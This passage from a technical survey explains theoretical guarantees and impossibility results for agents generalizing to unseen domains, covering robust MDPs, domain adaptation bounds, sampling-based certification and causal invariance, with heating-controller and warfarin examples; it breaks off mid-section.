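The recursion needs the nominal probabilities in every state, but an agent that learns by acting may never visit some states. Lu and colleagues show the consequences in an example with two states and two actions. For the heating controller, the two states are clear pipes and frozen pipes. The task lasts three steps and gives a reward of 1 for each step with clear pipes. The pipes start clear and never freeze in training. If they were frozen at the second step, one action would thaw them with probability p and the other with a smaller probability q. The two possible worlds differ only in which action is more likely to thaw the pipes.

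The uncertainty set allows each probability to shift by ρ, so in the least favorable domain clear pipes freeze with probability ρ. Take p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1. At the second step, clear pipes are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Frozen pipes are worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with the better action and 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 with the worse one. The robust value at the start is therefore

- 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.79 with the better action, and
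- 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.71 with the worse action.

The agent never sees frozen pipes in training, so the two-world proof applies. Whatever the agent does, its losses in the two worlds add up to 0.08 per episode, so it loses at least 0.04 in at least one of them. After K episodes, the total loss in at least one world is at least 0.04 × K, or ρ(p − q)K/2 in general. Lu and colleagues build longer tasks from the same example and get a bound that grows as ρHK.

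This total, called the regret, compares the agent with the policy that has the best robust value, not with the best policy for each domain. If regret grows in proportion to K, the average loss per episode does not approach zero, however many episodes the agent plays. That loss is proportional to ρ, though, so a designer who expects only tiny changes might accept it.

Lu and colleagues call the cause *support shift*, meaning that some states that occur under the test conditions never occur in the training data. Knowing that the real domain lies within ρ of the training domain does not help if the agent cannot learn what the training domain is like in those states. Here, unlike in the tree, a simulator that can start in any state solves the problem, because the designer can start it with frozen pipes and try both actions. A data set that already covers frozen pipes would also solve it.

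The problem remains if the state is rare in training instead of missing. If the pipes freeze in training with probability 2^(−H), every state is possible, but the agent would need exponentially many episodes to learn about frozen pipes.

### The condition that restores learning

Lu and colleagues recover a guarantee under a "vanishing minimal value" assumption, which says that the lowest optimal robust value of any state is zero and that the agent does not start in a state with that value. One way to satisfy it is to have a fail state, which earns no reward and which the agent cannot leave, such as a burst boiler that nobody will repair that winter. They apply this to inventory control, where a shop that falls too far behind on its orders enters a permanent emergency state.

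The assumption works because it makes the agent's choices irrelevant in the worst state. In the least favorable domain, the shifted probability always goes to that state, so the agent does not need to know how to act in other states that training never reaches. Lu and colleagues prove that the minimum in the recursion then equals 1 − ρ times a minimum over distributions that use only the next states seen under the nominal probabilities.

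Adding a burst boiler to the pipes example shows the drawback of this assumption. In the least favorable domain, the boiler now bursts instead of the pipes freezing, and the best robust value is 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71, whichever action the agent would take with frozen pipes. An agent that has never seen ice achieves this value without learning anything new about thawing pipes, because the best achievable value has dropped from 2.79 to 2.71. The assumption is therefore reasonable where such disasters can happen, but a designer should not add one to the model just to obtain a proof.

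Under the assumption, Lu and colleagues' algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows as min(H, 1/ρ) × H²SA/ε², up to logarithmic factors, to find a policy within ε of the best robust value, where S is the number of states. A larger uncertainty set can therefore reduce the number of episodes needed. For H = 50, the first factor is 50 when ρ = 0 but only 10 when ρ = 0.1, because the risk of failure at every step makes later rewards count for less.

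### Several agents without support shift

Farhat and colleagues extend the analysis to several agents that act at the same time, each with its own reward and uncertainty set. Regret here measures how much an agent could improve its worst-case reward by changing only its own policy. With support shift, regret again grows in proportion to K.

Some uncertainty sets cannot produce support shift. For example, a set based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, contains no distribution that gives positive probability to a next state that is impossible in training. But Farhat and colleagues prove that even without support shift, regret over K episodes in some games is at least of the order of √(K × N), where N is the number of joint actions. Ten boilers with five settings each have about 9.8 million joint actions so, ignoring constants, the average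 regret per episode would fall to 0.1 only after roughly 980 million episodes.

This hardness is milder because the average regret shrinks with experience. Farhat and colleagues attribute it to the agents' need to estimate the whole transition model to find the least favorable domain, which requires data on every joint action. Other researchers have avoided this dependence for special uncertainty sets, but Farhat and colleagues leave open whether anyone can avoid it in general settings.

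### Similar inputs and the same labels

Supervised learning has its own version of the problem, called domain adaptation. A learner receives labeled examples from a source domain and unlabeled examples from a target domain, and has to predict the target's labels. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions that researchers often use to justify it:

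- **Covariate shift:** the probability of each label, given the input, is the same in both domains. Only the frequencies of the inputs change.
- **Small divergence:** the two domains give similar probabilities to every set of inputs on which two of the learner's candidate classifiers could disagree.
- **Small joint error:** some candidate classifier does well in both domains. The symbol λ stands for the lowest possible sum of its two error rates.

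The second and third assumptions together are enough to bound the target error. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard bound, in which the target error is at most the sum of the source error, half the divergence, λ, and a term for the limited size of the samples. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift cannot replace either assumption.

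An example with 1,000 evenly spaced points on a line shows why covariate shift cannot replace a small joint error, even when the divergence is small. The 500 odd-numbered points are the source inputs, all with label 0, and the 500 even-numbered points are the target inputs. The classifiers are thresholds, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Two thresholds can disagree only on an interval, and any interval contains almost the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift holds automatically because no point occurs in both domains. But the learner sees the same data whether the even points all have label 0 or all have label 1. As in the two-world proof, it must be wrong at least half the time in one of these cases. Assuming a small joint error λ would exclude the second case, since no threshold can predict 0 on the odd points and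 1 on the even ones.

Divergence matters for a similar reason. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 elsewhere. The target inputs all lie between 0.95 and 1, in gaps between the source points. If their labels are all 1, the classifier that always predicts 1 is perfect on the target and wrong on 10% of the source. If their labels are all 0, the classifier that predicts 0 above 0.85 and 1 below it is perfect on the target and wrong on 5% of the source. The joint error is small in both cases, and the learner again cannot determine from the data which case holds.

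Ordinary training would choose the cut-off at 0.85. A popular alternative, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs, would predict 1. Each method is completely right in one case and completely wrong in the other.

Using a richer set of classifiers does not solve the problem. If the learner in the first example can also tell odd points from even ones, λ falls to 0, but the divergence rises to its maximum and the bound becomes useless. Redko and colleagues also note that estimating λ usually requires some labeled target data. A designer without such data has to argue for a small λ on other grounds.

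Later results also limit what can be gained from shared features and stronger assumptions. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* shows by counterexample that learning features that look the same in both domains, with low source error, does not ensure success on the target. For example, a temperature sensor might have reversed wiring in the target building. If high and low readings were equally common in both buildings, the features would look the same, but a rule that was perfect in the first building would always be wrong in the second. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings most of those examples can be unlabeled target data, but a zero-shot agent has none before it is deployed.

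### From labels to sequences of actions

The impossibility theorems apply directly to reinforcement learning, because classification is a one-step reinforcement learning task. The observation is the input, the action is the predicted label, and the reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. A zero-shot agent has less information about the target domain than Ben-David and colleagues' learner, which receives unlabeled target inputs.

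The positive bound does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because it assumes that inputs come from a fixed distribution, whereas an agent's actions affect which states it sees next. Even if the states visited in training differ little between domains, the states that a different policy would visit can differ much more. Mistakes can also accumulate over the steps of a task. A controller with an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps completes the task without a mistake only 37% of the time.

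Covariate shift is also harder to define for sequential decisions. The best action in a state depends on what happens afterward, so it can change between domains even if the reward for every state and action stays the same. In the corridors of Malik and colleagues' second construction, for example, all domains have the same reward function, but small changes in the dynamics determine which routes are worth taking.

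## Guarantees from bounded distance or random sampling of domains

Either of two assumptions linking unseen domains to the training domains can give a guarantee. The first is that every unseen domain differs from a training domain by no more than a stated amount. This gives a lower limit on the worst-case reward, but only if the amount is very small. The second is that the training domains are a random sample from the distribution that will supply the later ones. This limits how common bad domains are, but it limits how bad the worst one is only under further conditions.

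### The simulation lemma

The previous section used the simulation lemma without deriving it. The lemma compares two domains with the same states, actions and starting state, in which the total reward always lies between 0 and 1. As in Weak Proximity, ξ_r and ξ_tr limit how far their rewards and next-state probabilities differ. Over H steps, any policy's expected rewards in the two domains then differ by at most

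H(ξ_r + ξ_tr).

Malik and colleagues prove this by comparing the probabilities of whole runs. It is easier to see by imagining the same policy running in both domains side by side:

1. Both runs start in the same state. If the policy is random, both use the same random numbers, so they take the same actions for as long as their histories agree.
2. Two distributions within ξ_tr of each other can share their random draws in such a way that the next states differ with probability at most ξ_tr. The runs therefore separate at some point during the H steps with probability at most Hξ_tr.
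3. If they never separate, their rewards differ by at most ξ_r at each step, or Hξ_r in total.
4. If they do separate, their total rewards can differ by as much as 1. This adds at most Hξ_tr to the expected difference.

With 100 steps and both gaps at 0.001, a policy loses at most 0.2 when it moves between domains. A policy that earns 0.9 in training therefore earns at least 0.7 in every domain within those gaps. With both gaps at 0.01, the bound is 2, which is vacuous because no policy can lose more than 1. The lower bound of Malik and colleagues uses reward gaps of order 1/H, the scale at which the lemma stops giving a useful bound.

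If all of D_all lies within these gaps of one training domain, ordinary training there nearly solves the maximin problem. The best policy for the training domain earns at least as much there as the true maximin policy, which earns at least its own worst-case reward there. Moving to any other domain lowers a policy's reward by at most H(ξ_r + ξ_tr), so the trained policy's worst-case reward is within that amount of the best possible. The guarantee for regret is weaker. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) points out that a policy optimized in the wrong domain can fall short of the best policy for the right one by up to twice the gap, because the first policy may earn more in the wrong domain than in the right one, while the second earns less.

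Lobel and Parr also show that the usual bound is looser than necessary. It adds the same ξ_tr at every step, even for runs that have already separated, so the sum can exceed 100%. They instead track the probability the two domains still share, which is at least (1 − ξ_tr)^t after t steps. With identical rewards, 100 steps and ξ_tr = 0.01, the runs separate with probability at most 63%, so the policy loses at most 0.63 instead of 1. But if the rewards can also differ by 0.01 at every step, the bound is 1 again.

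A better proof cannot remove the remaining loss, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of domains that reaches their bound exactly. They work with discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less. In one domain, the agent collects the full reward forever. In the other, it collects slightly less and has a small chance at each step of entering a state that gives no reward from then on.

The lemma's conditions are strict in other ways too. If powering a valve opens it in one building and shuts it in another, the transition gap between the two buildings is 1, so a limit of 0.001 excludes the second. The limits on the gaps must also hold in every state, including states the agent never reached in training, such as frozen pipes. The lemma also covers only rewards and dynamics. In Sonar and colleagues' example of the coloured key, both gaps are 0, yet a robot that has learned to look for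 red can fail when the key is green. The same argument could include a third gap for observations, but a colour change that always occurs would make that gap 1.

### Passing a random sample of domains

Suppose a company picks 100 of its buildings at random and none of them has a code C valve. The company learns nothing from the sample about how code C valves work, so the two-world proof still applies. But code C is probably rare, and the company can calculate how rare.

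Take a policy that somebody fixed in advance and a pass mark, such as an average reward of 0.6. If the policy fails in a fraction γ of the distribution of domains, it passes n independently drawn domains with probability (1 − γ)^n, which is at most e^(−γn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for γ gives the guarantee. With confidence 1 − δ, a policy that passes all n domains fails in at most a fraction

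ln(1/δ)/n

of the distribution. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05 this is 3%. The confidence refers to the luck of the draw: a policy that fails in more than 3% of the distribution would pass all 100 domains less than 5% of the time.

The formula changes if the designer used the same domains to choose the policy. With enough candidates, a bad one may pass by luck. For a finite class Π of candidates, adding up their chances of a lucky pass puts ln|Π| in the numerator, where |Π| is the number of candidates. At 95% confidence, the limits on the failing fraction are:

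| Candidate policies | 100 sampled domains | 1,000 sampled domains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 16.8% | 1.7% |

Because the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, a manageable number of sampled domains is enough for a million candidates, but not for a neural network. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so the limit stays above 100% until the designer has sampled about 22 million domains.

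The ln|Π| term disappears if the policy is tested on domains that were not used to choose it. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) therefore divides the sampled domains into a training set and a verification set. Its running example is a drone that must reach a target past obstacles, where each day's weather is a new draw from an unknown distribution. In light wind the drone can safely take the short route, but a policy that has to work in all conditions may need a detour. The guarantee comes only from the verification days, so any method may produce the policy from the training days. This freedom is useful because finding the policy can be hard. The paper cites a proof that finding the memoryless policy with the best worst-case performance is NP-hard even for two fully known domains.

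With fresh domains, the designer doesn't have to choose a pass mark beforehand either. If the lowest reward in 100 verification domains is 0.55, then with 95% confidence at least 97% of the distribution has a reward of 0.55 or more. Schnitzer and colleagues also let the user discard the worst few results in exchange for a higher risk. If the designer discards the five lowest of 100 and uses the sixth as the limit, the guaranteed reward can be higher, but the fraction of domains below it may then be about 10%.

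All this assumes that the designer knows the policy's true average reward in each sampled domain, but it has to be estimated from a limited number of runs. For each verification domain, Schnitzer and colleagues compute a range of transition probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence, and count only the reward that the policy would earn under the worst probabilities in that range. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025), a paper on supervised learning, splits the permitted error probability equally between the choice of domains and the measurements inside them. With 100 domains and δ = 0.05, this split raises the limit from 3% to 3.7%. Ensuring that no true average is more than 0.05 below the measured one also requires 1,659 runs in each domain, each in a newly drawn environment. Each domain still needs runs, however many domains are sampled. *How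 Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026), also on supervised learning, derives a sufficient number of samples per domain that falls as the number of domains grows, but only down to a fixed minimum.

A guarantee is also possible without setting domains aside. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) solves the maximin problem on the sampled domains as a game, much as Wald did, and counts the domains that receive positive weight in the adversary's mixture. Only these domains determine the solution, so if there are few of them, a new domain is unlikely to change it. However, the method needs the exact dynamics of every sampled domain, a requirement that Schnitzer and colleagues set out to remove.

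### Classes too large to count

The number of candidates is a crude measure of how easily a learner can be fooled, because many candidates may behave almost identically. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) replace this number with a finer measure for binary classification. They assume only that some classifier in the class has an acceptable error rate in every domain.

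Their measure uses an error limit τ and a margin α. The class "shatters" a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some classifier has an error below τ − α throughout the first group and above τ throughout the second. The *domain shattering dimension*, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If d is large, every pattern of success and failure is possible across many domains, so good results in some of them are weak evidence about the others. If the domains are so alike that no classifier can do well in one and badly in another, d is at most 1, however many classifiers there are.

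The learner in their proof picks the classifier whose highest error across the n sampled domains is lowest, which is the maximin rule applied to the sample. If some classifier has an error far enough below τ in every domain, then with confidence 1 − δ the learner's choice exceeds τ in a fraction of the distribution that is at most of the order of

(d ln²n + ln(1/δ))/n.

Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/n for any algorithm. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring constants, the upper bound is 8.5% and the lower bound is 0.13%. The lower bound uses a slightly stricter error limit, and its construction may add a few domains to the original family. Some such addition is unavoidable because, in some families, d is large but a learner needs no training domains.

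Ordinary training on the pooled data would not be enough, because it minimizes only the average error. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, it selects a classifier with no errors in half of the domains and an error of 0.5 in the rest over one with an error of 0.3 everywhere.

The dimension d is at most a constant times V × ln(1/α), where V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. This makes the result usable for infinite classes. But Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that d is generally hard to compute, so a designer can rarely use it to decide how many domains to collect.

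They note that their method extends to other prediction tasks, but they do not treat reinforcement learning. The counting part of the argument would carry over, because it needs only a table with one row per candidate and one column per domain, and the entries could be rewards. The table would be harder to fill in, because a single set of labeled examples can score every classifier, whereas scoring a very different policy usually takes new runs.

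For reinforcement learning, *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* proves a guarantee for average reward. Its algorithm samples a set of domains and estimates the dynamics and rewards of each, adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. In each round, it finds the policy with the highest estimated reward, averaged across the sampled domains, runs it once in each, and updates the estimates. At the end, it returns one of the policies it used, chosen at random. With probability at least 2/3, this policy's average reward over the whole distribution of domains is within ε of the best average that any single policy can achieve. Repeating the procedure and keeping the best result raises this probability.

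This takes on the order of HSA/ε² domains for S states and A actions when any policy is allowed. Under some smoothness conditions, k replaces HSA for policies described by k parameters. Each domain also needs about H²S²A/ε² episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a tiny task with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps would need 20,000 domains and 2 million episodes in each for ε = 0.1.

A policy's average reward puts some limit on how common bad domains are. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a policy averages 0.9, it can earn 0.5 or less in at most 20% of the distribution. But a designer who mostly cares about bad domains can get a much stronger guarantee from the verification sample above, with far less effort.

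### When a sample reaches the worst domain

A guarantee that the policy fails in at most 3% of domains doesn't limit how badly it does in those domains. A domain that is drawn with probability 0.001 is missing from about 90% of random samples of 100, and the policy may earn a reward of 0 in that domain.

The gap closes if every domain has at least some known probability p. There can then be at most 1/p domains. A sample of n misses any particular one with probability at most e^(−pn), so it misses at least one of them with probability at most e^(−pn)/p. Setting this equal to δ shows that about

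ln(1/(pδ))/p

draws are enough to meet every domain with confidence 1 − δ. For p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 that is 760 draws. The training minimum is then the worst-case reward, for the unexciting reason that no unseen domain is left.

Checking a single policy fixed in advance takes fewer draws. Suppose that if the policy fails in any domain, it fails in at least 1% of the distribution. Then 300 fresh draws without a failure give the designer 95% confidence that it fails in no domain, even without testing every one.

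Neither calculation works if the domains form a continuum, such as wind speeds. Each exact wind speed has probability 0, so p would be 0. Combining the two assumptions can still give a guarantee, because the combination allows rare domains as long as each resembles a common one.

Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Representation via Representations*, state such a condition for supervised learning. They call a collection of domains *well-represented* if every domain in it lies within a distance D of some domain that has probability at least p. With high probability, the error in *any* domain, seen or unseen, is then at most

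(2/p) × (average training error + sampling terms) + D.

The factor 2/p comes from using an average to bound a maximum. In a large enough sample, a domain with probability p makes up at least p/2 of the training domains, half its expected share. If its error is E, it contributes at least E × p/2 to the average, so E is at most 2/p times the average. The error on an unseen neighbour can be higher by at most D. With p = 0.1 and an average training error of 0.01, the bound is 0.2 + D, even without the sampling terms. With p = 0.01 and the same average error, the bound is 2 + D, which is useless.

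Deng and colleagues define distance by comparing inputs, so a domain with the same inputs but reversed labels would be at distance 0. The step from a domain to its neighbour is sound if D instead limits how much any candidate's error rate can differ between the two. Dwork and colleagues define the distance this way in their later paper.

The simulation lemma bounds how much an agent's total reward can differ between domains with similar rewards and transition probabilities. Suppose the designer can divide the possible winds into ranges, each with a probability of at least 0.01, such that rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most 0.001 within a range. After 760 random draws, the sample contains a domain from every range with 95% confidence. For a 100-step task, the agent's total reward in any domain is then within 0.2 of its reward in a tested domain, so the worst-case reward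 is at least the sample minimum minus 0.2. This guarantee covers domains the agent has never met, but it requires the designer to know that the ranges are common enough and narrow enough.

### Can anyone check these assumptions?

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) calls the assumption that domains are sampled independently from a fixed distribution "unverifiable", because nobody has access to the distribution itself. A limit on the distance between the training domains and an unseen domain is no easier to confirm without data from the unseen domain. Even with such data, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials without a fault to show with 95% confidence that a fault absent in training has a probability of at most 0.001, and those trials cover only one action in one state.

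None of the sampling bounds requires the designer to know the distribution of domains, which answers part of the objection. Schnitzer and colleagues treat the distribution as unknown, and their guarantee holds whatever it is. But the designer does have to know that the sampled domains and the later ones are drawn independently from the same distribution. If a drone team flies on 100 summer days, its sample doesn't include winter, and the days aren't independent because one windy day often follows another.

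A moderate mismatch between the sampled domains and those met after deployment weakens the guarantee but does not remove it. If no domain is more than five times as common after deployment as it was in the sampling, a failing fraction of 3% can rise to at most 15%. The factor of five is an assumption, but people who know the application can debate whether it is reasonable. No factor is large enough if deployment includes a kind of domain that the sampling could never have produced.

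Albuquerque and colleagues answer their own objection by assuming instead, again for supervised learning, that unseen domains lie close to *mixtures* of the training domains. They argue that "one must assume something about the test domains" because a no-free-lunch result rules out success on every possible distribution. In reinforcement learning, suppose an unseen domain is an exact mixture, with 70% of its buildings from one training domain and 30% from another. A policy's reward there is the weighted average of its rewards in those two domains, so it cannot be below its lowest reward across the training domains. This holds for any proportions, even if the unseen domain is far from every training domain.

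For domains that are not exact mixtures, the bound from Albuquerque and colleagues adds three terms: the distance to the nearest mixture, a term for differences in how the domains label the same input, and the largest distance between any two training domains. They train their model to shrink the last term by hiding which domain an example came from. A designer can estimate only this term from training data, because the other two depend on the unseen domain. For an exact mixture with shared labels, it is unnecessary because the weighted average is already the exact error. Albuquerque and colleagues consider their assumption more likely to hold in practice than independent sampling, which is plausible, but it is no easier to verify.

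A designer can sometimes make the sampling assumption true. A company with 5,000 buildings can use a random number generator to draw 100 from its own list and test the controller in each. If the controller passes every test, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 150 of the 5,000. This conclusion is valid as long as the list is complete and the buildings do not change. To be equally confident that the controller fails in none of the buildings, the company has to test 4,750 of them.

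## Guarantees from causal invariance

The guarantees in the previous section cover unseen domains that are close to the training domains or drawn from the same distribution. A causal assumption can extend guarantees to domains that meet neither condition. It allows some parts of the world to change by any amount, as long as the process that turns situations and actions into rewards stays the same.

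### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a list of assignments, one for each variable. Each assignment computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and some random noise. For a heating controller in an office, the list might be:

- people := noise
- CO₂ reading := γ × people + noise
- boiler setting := whatever the policy chooses after seeing the reading
- reward := a function of people, boiler setting and noise

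Here "people" is the number of people in the office compared with a normal day, which the controller cannot observe. People give off heat, so a full office needs a lower boiler setting.

An intervention replaces one or more assignments and leaves the rest unchanged. If the owner installs fans that speed up sharply as the office fills, the CO₂ reading may start to fall when people arrive, so γ changes from positive to negative. People still give off as much heat as before. In general, a mechanism stays fixed unless something changes that mechanism itself, but correlations are less stable. With the new fans, a high reading no longer means a low boiler setting is best, even though the assignment for the reward is the same.

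Saengkyongam and colleagues use such models to describe how domains differ in a one-step contextual bandit. Their models contain hidden variables U, observed features X, an action A and a reward R. Each domain may have its own assignments for U and X, but all domains share the assignment for R. The policy is the assignment for A and can use only X.

### A feature that changes sign

The reversed correlation described in the report's first section comes from their Example 1, which has one hidden variable and two observed features (the superscripts are labels, not powers):

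- X¹ = γU + noise
- X² = α + noise
- reward for action 0 = β₁X² + U + noise
- reward for action 1 = β₂X² − U + noise

Only γ and α differ between domains. Suppose that U and all the noise terms are standard normal and that X² has no direct effect on the reward, so β₁ = β₂ = 0. A policy that follows X¹, taking action 0 when X¹ is positive and action 1 otherwise, then has an expected reward of

γ/√(1 + γ²) × √(2/π).

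This is about +0.56 when γ = 1 and −0.56 when γ = −1. A policy that ignores X¹ earns 0 in both domains. If D_all consists of these two domains, no policy has a minimum reward above 0. X¹ has the same distribution in both but opposite implications for U, so a policy loses in one domain whatever it gains from X¹ in the other.

The safe policy does better when X² is informative. With β₁ = 1, β₂ = −1 and α = 0, the expected rewards are:

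| Domain | Best policy using only X² | Policy using X¹ and X², trained where γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| X¹ is pure noise with the same spread | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| γ = −1 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

### When nothing relevant is hidden

The problem disappears if the agent can observe U. In the version without X², the agent would then take action 0 whenever U is positive and earn 0.80 in every domain, raising the best worst-case reward from 0 to 0.80.

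Saengkyongam and colleagues prove this more generally. If the observed features account for every effect of the domain on the reward, a designer can pool the data from all training domains, ignore which domain each record came from, and train in the ordinary way. With enough data, even from a single domain, the resulting policy has the highest possible worst-case reward, because the expected reward of each action, given the features, is the same in every domain. The best action for each combination of features is therefore also the same, and a policy that always takes it is the best in every domain, including the worst one.

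This condition resembles covariate shift, which Ben-David and colleagues showed is too weak for a guarantee. But Saengkyongam and colleagues also assume that every combination of features can occur in every domain, which rules out the earlier counterexample with odd and even points.

### Invariant sets and the theorem

When something relevant is hidden, the agent must be selective about the features it uses. A set of observed features is *invariant* if, for any policy that uses only those features, the distribution of the reward given their values is the same in every domain. In Example 1, the set containing only X² is invariant. No set containing X¹ is invariant, because when X¹ = 2, U is probably about +1 where γ = 1 and about −1 where γ = −1, so knowing the domain would still help to predict the reward.

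An invariant policy uses only the features in some invariant set. Theorem 1 of Saengkyongam and colleagues concerns the invariant policy with the highest total expected reward over the training domains. In every domain, this policy earns at least as much as any policy that always takes the same action. Under further assumptions, no policy of any kind has a higher worst-case reward. The proof of that stronger claim has three steps:

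1. For a given invariant set, the best action for each combination of its features is the same in every domain. The policy that does best in training among those that use the set therefore does best among them everywhere.
2. One invariant set contains all the others. Extra information cannot hurt a policy that uses it correctly, so the best policy for this largest set is the best invariant policy in every domain.
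3. Take any other policy and any domain. D_all also contains a matching domain, where the observed features have the same distribution but the unstable ones reveal nothing about the reward. There, the other policy cannot beat the best invariant policy, which earns the same in both domains. Its lowest reward is therefore no higher than that of the invariant policy.

The theorem identifies the best policy but does not give its worst-case reward. In Example 1 with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 2, both actions earn low rewards when X² is very negative, and the best invariant policy earns about −10 in a domain with α = −10. A hospital that requires a reward of at least 0.40 would not know from the theorem whether the policy qualifies.

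### What breaks without each assumption

The model already assumes that all domains share the assignment for the reward and that causes never run in a circle. The theorem and the method for finding invariant sets need several more assumptions:

- *An invariant set exists.* This fails if domains differ in a hidden variable that directly affects the reward, because no observed feature can then fully account for the difference. Reversed valves with identical codes are such a case, since the type of valve is hidden, determines the reward and differs between domains.
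- *Every hidden variable directly affects the reward.* Without this, there may be no largest invariant set. Saengkyongam and colleagues give an example with four features in which {X¹, X⁴} and {X², X³} are both invariant but no set of three or more is. The pair that does better in training may do worse in a new domain. The comparison with fixed actions still holds.
- *For every domain, D_all contains a matching one without confounding*, meaning that the unstable features have lost their connection to the hidden variables. If γ instead always lies between 0.5 and 1 in the version without X², following X¹ earns at least 0.36 everywhere, and the invariant policy's 0 is needlessly cautious.
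- *Every combination of features can occur in every domain.* Without this, a new domain may contain something like the code C valve, for which the training data do not determine the best action.
- *Statistical invariance reflects the causal structure.* Two unstable influences could happen to cancel out exactly and make an unsuitable set look invariant. In linear models with coefficients drawn from a continuous distribution, this has probability zero.
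- *Any invariance that holds across the training domains holds across all domains.*

The first two assumptions together also rule out domains that act directly on a hidden variable, because no invariant set can exist in that case if every hidden variable affects the reward directly. In a drug study, for example, a hidden gene could not be more common on one continent than another unless some observed feature explained the difference.

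The matching-domain assumption works like the burst boiler example two sections earlier. It adds domains in which the alternatives to the invariant policy do badly, but it does not raise the invariant policy's own reward.

Training data cannot confirm the linking assumption, the last item on the list. Suppose that γ = 1 in every training domain and only α varies. The relation between the two features and the reward is then identical across the training domains, so {X¹, X²} looks invariant however much data the designer collects. The method selects it because it gives a higher training reward than {X²} alone. That choice is correct if γ = 1 in all other domains too, but if an unseen domain has γ = −1, the reward there drops to 0.33 in the case shown in the table. The training data are the same in both cases. Varied training domains make the assumption more plausible, since a domain with a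 different γ would reveal that X¹ is unstable, but they can only rule out candidate feature sets.

### Simulations and a study of drug doses

To find invariant sets, Saengkyongam and colleagues test every subset of the features. They fit one model of the reward to the data from all domains and check whether its errors have the same average in each domain. If the policy that collected the data used X¹, even {X²} can fail this test, because the domain affected X¹, X¹ affected the action, and the action affected the reward. They therefore resample the records to imitate a policy that uses only the features under test. This requires the original policy to have tried every action in every situation. Among the sets that pass, the algorithm chooses the one whose best policy has the highest estimated reward.

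Their first simulation, a version of Example 1 with three actions, assumes the designer already knows that {X²} is invariant. They trained two policies on 10,000 records from two or six domains, then measured each policy's regret in many new domains. The invariant policy's regret stayed within a limit, but the regret of the policy that used both features did not, and it could be much larger in domains far from the training domains.

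In a second simulation, the algorithm had to find the invariant set itself. Over 500 repetitions at each of five sample sizes, from 1,000 to 81,000 records, it usually accepted {X²}. It accepted the wrong sets less often as the data grew, and more training domains helped even when the total number of records stayed the same. With few records, a set may therefore pass only because the test is too weak to reject it.

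The study of real patients concerns warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies widely from person to person. The data cover about 5,700 patients treated by 21 research groups on four continents. The records do not include the continent, so Saengkyongam and colleagues sorted the groups into four clusters by the racial mix of their patients and treated each cluster as a domain. The policy used ten features (four demographic, four clinical and two genetic) to choose a low, medium or high dose, and the reward depended on how far that dose was from the patient's best dose. They tested on each cluster in turn after training on the other three.

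On the original data, the invariant method did about as well as two methods that ignored the domains. The clusters may not have differed enough for invariance to matter. A related search, for features that cause the reward, found none at the 5% significance level. This can happen when features are strongly correlated.

The researchers then introduced an unstable feature by hiding the two genetic features and adding an artificial one computed from them, with a different coefficient in each cluster. The invariant method got a higher reward than the other two in most test clusters and came close to a version designed to avoid the artificial feature. It failed in the third cluster, where it kept using that feature. The researchers suggest that the three training clusters may not have differed enough for the test to detect the instability. The study shows that the method can help when an unstable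 feature is present, but not that warfarin dosing involves such a feature in practice.

### Must a robust agent learn a causal model?

Saengkyongam and colleagues' method needs only a list of stable features, not a full causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that if an agent meets the more demanding goal of low regret under a large enough set of shifts, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the reward.

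The shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable in a way that does not depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant or switching 0 and 1. The shifts also include random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot train under it.

A small example shows how the agent's choices reveal the model. The agent guesses whether a hidden variable Y is 0 or 1 and earns 1 for a correct guess. Someone sets Y to 0 with probability q, otherwise leaves it alone, and tells the agent q. The agent should switch its guess from 1 to 0 when (1 − q) × P(Y = 1) falls below 1/2. If an optimal agent switches at q = 0.375, then P(Y = 1) must be 0.8. An agent with a regret of up to 0.02 might switch slightly too early or too late, so the same switch would only show that P(Y = 1) is between 0.784 and 0.816. Repeating the procedure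 with another variable X forced to 0 and then to 1 shows whether X affects Y.

Richens and Everitt show that the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, though weak causal links may be lost. They also prove the reverse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. Their theorem has several conditions:

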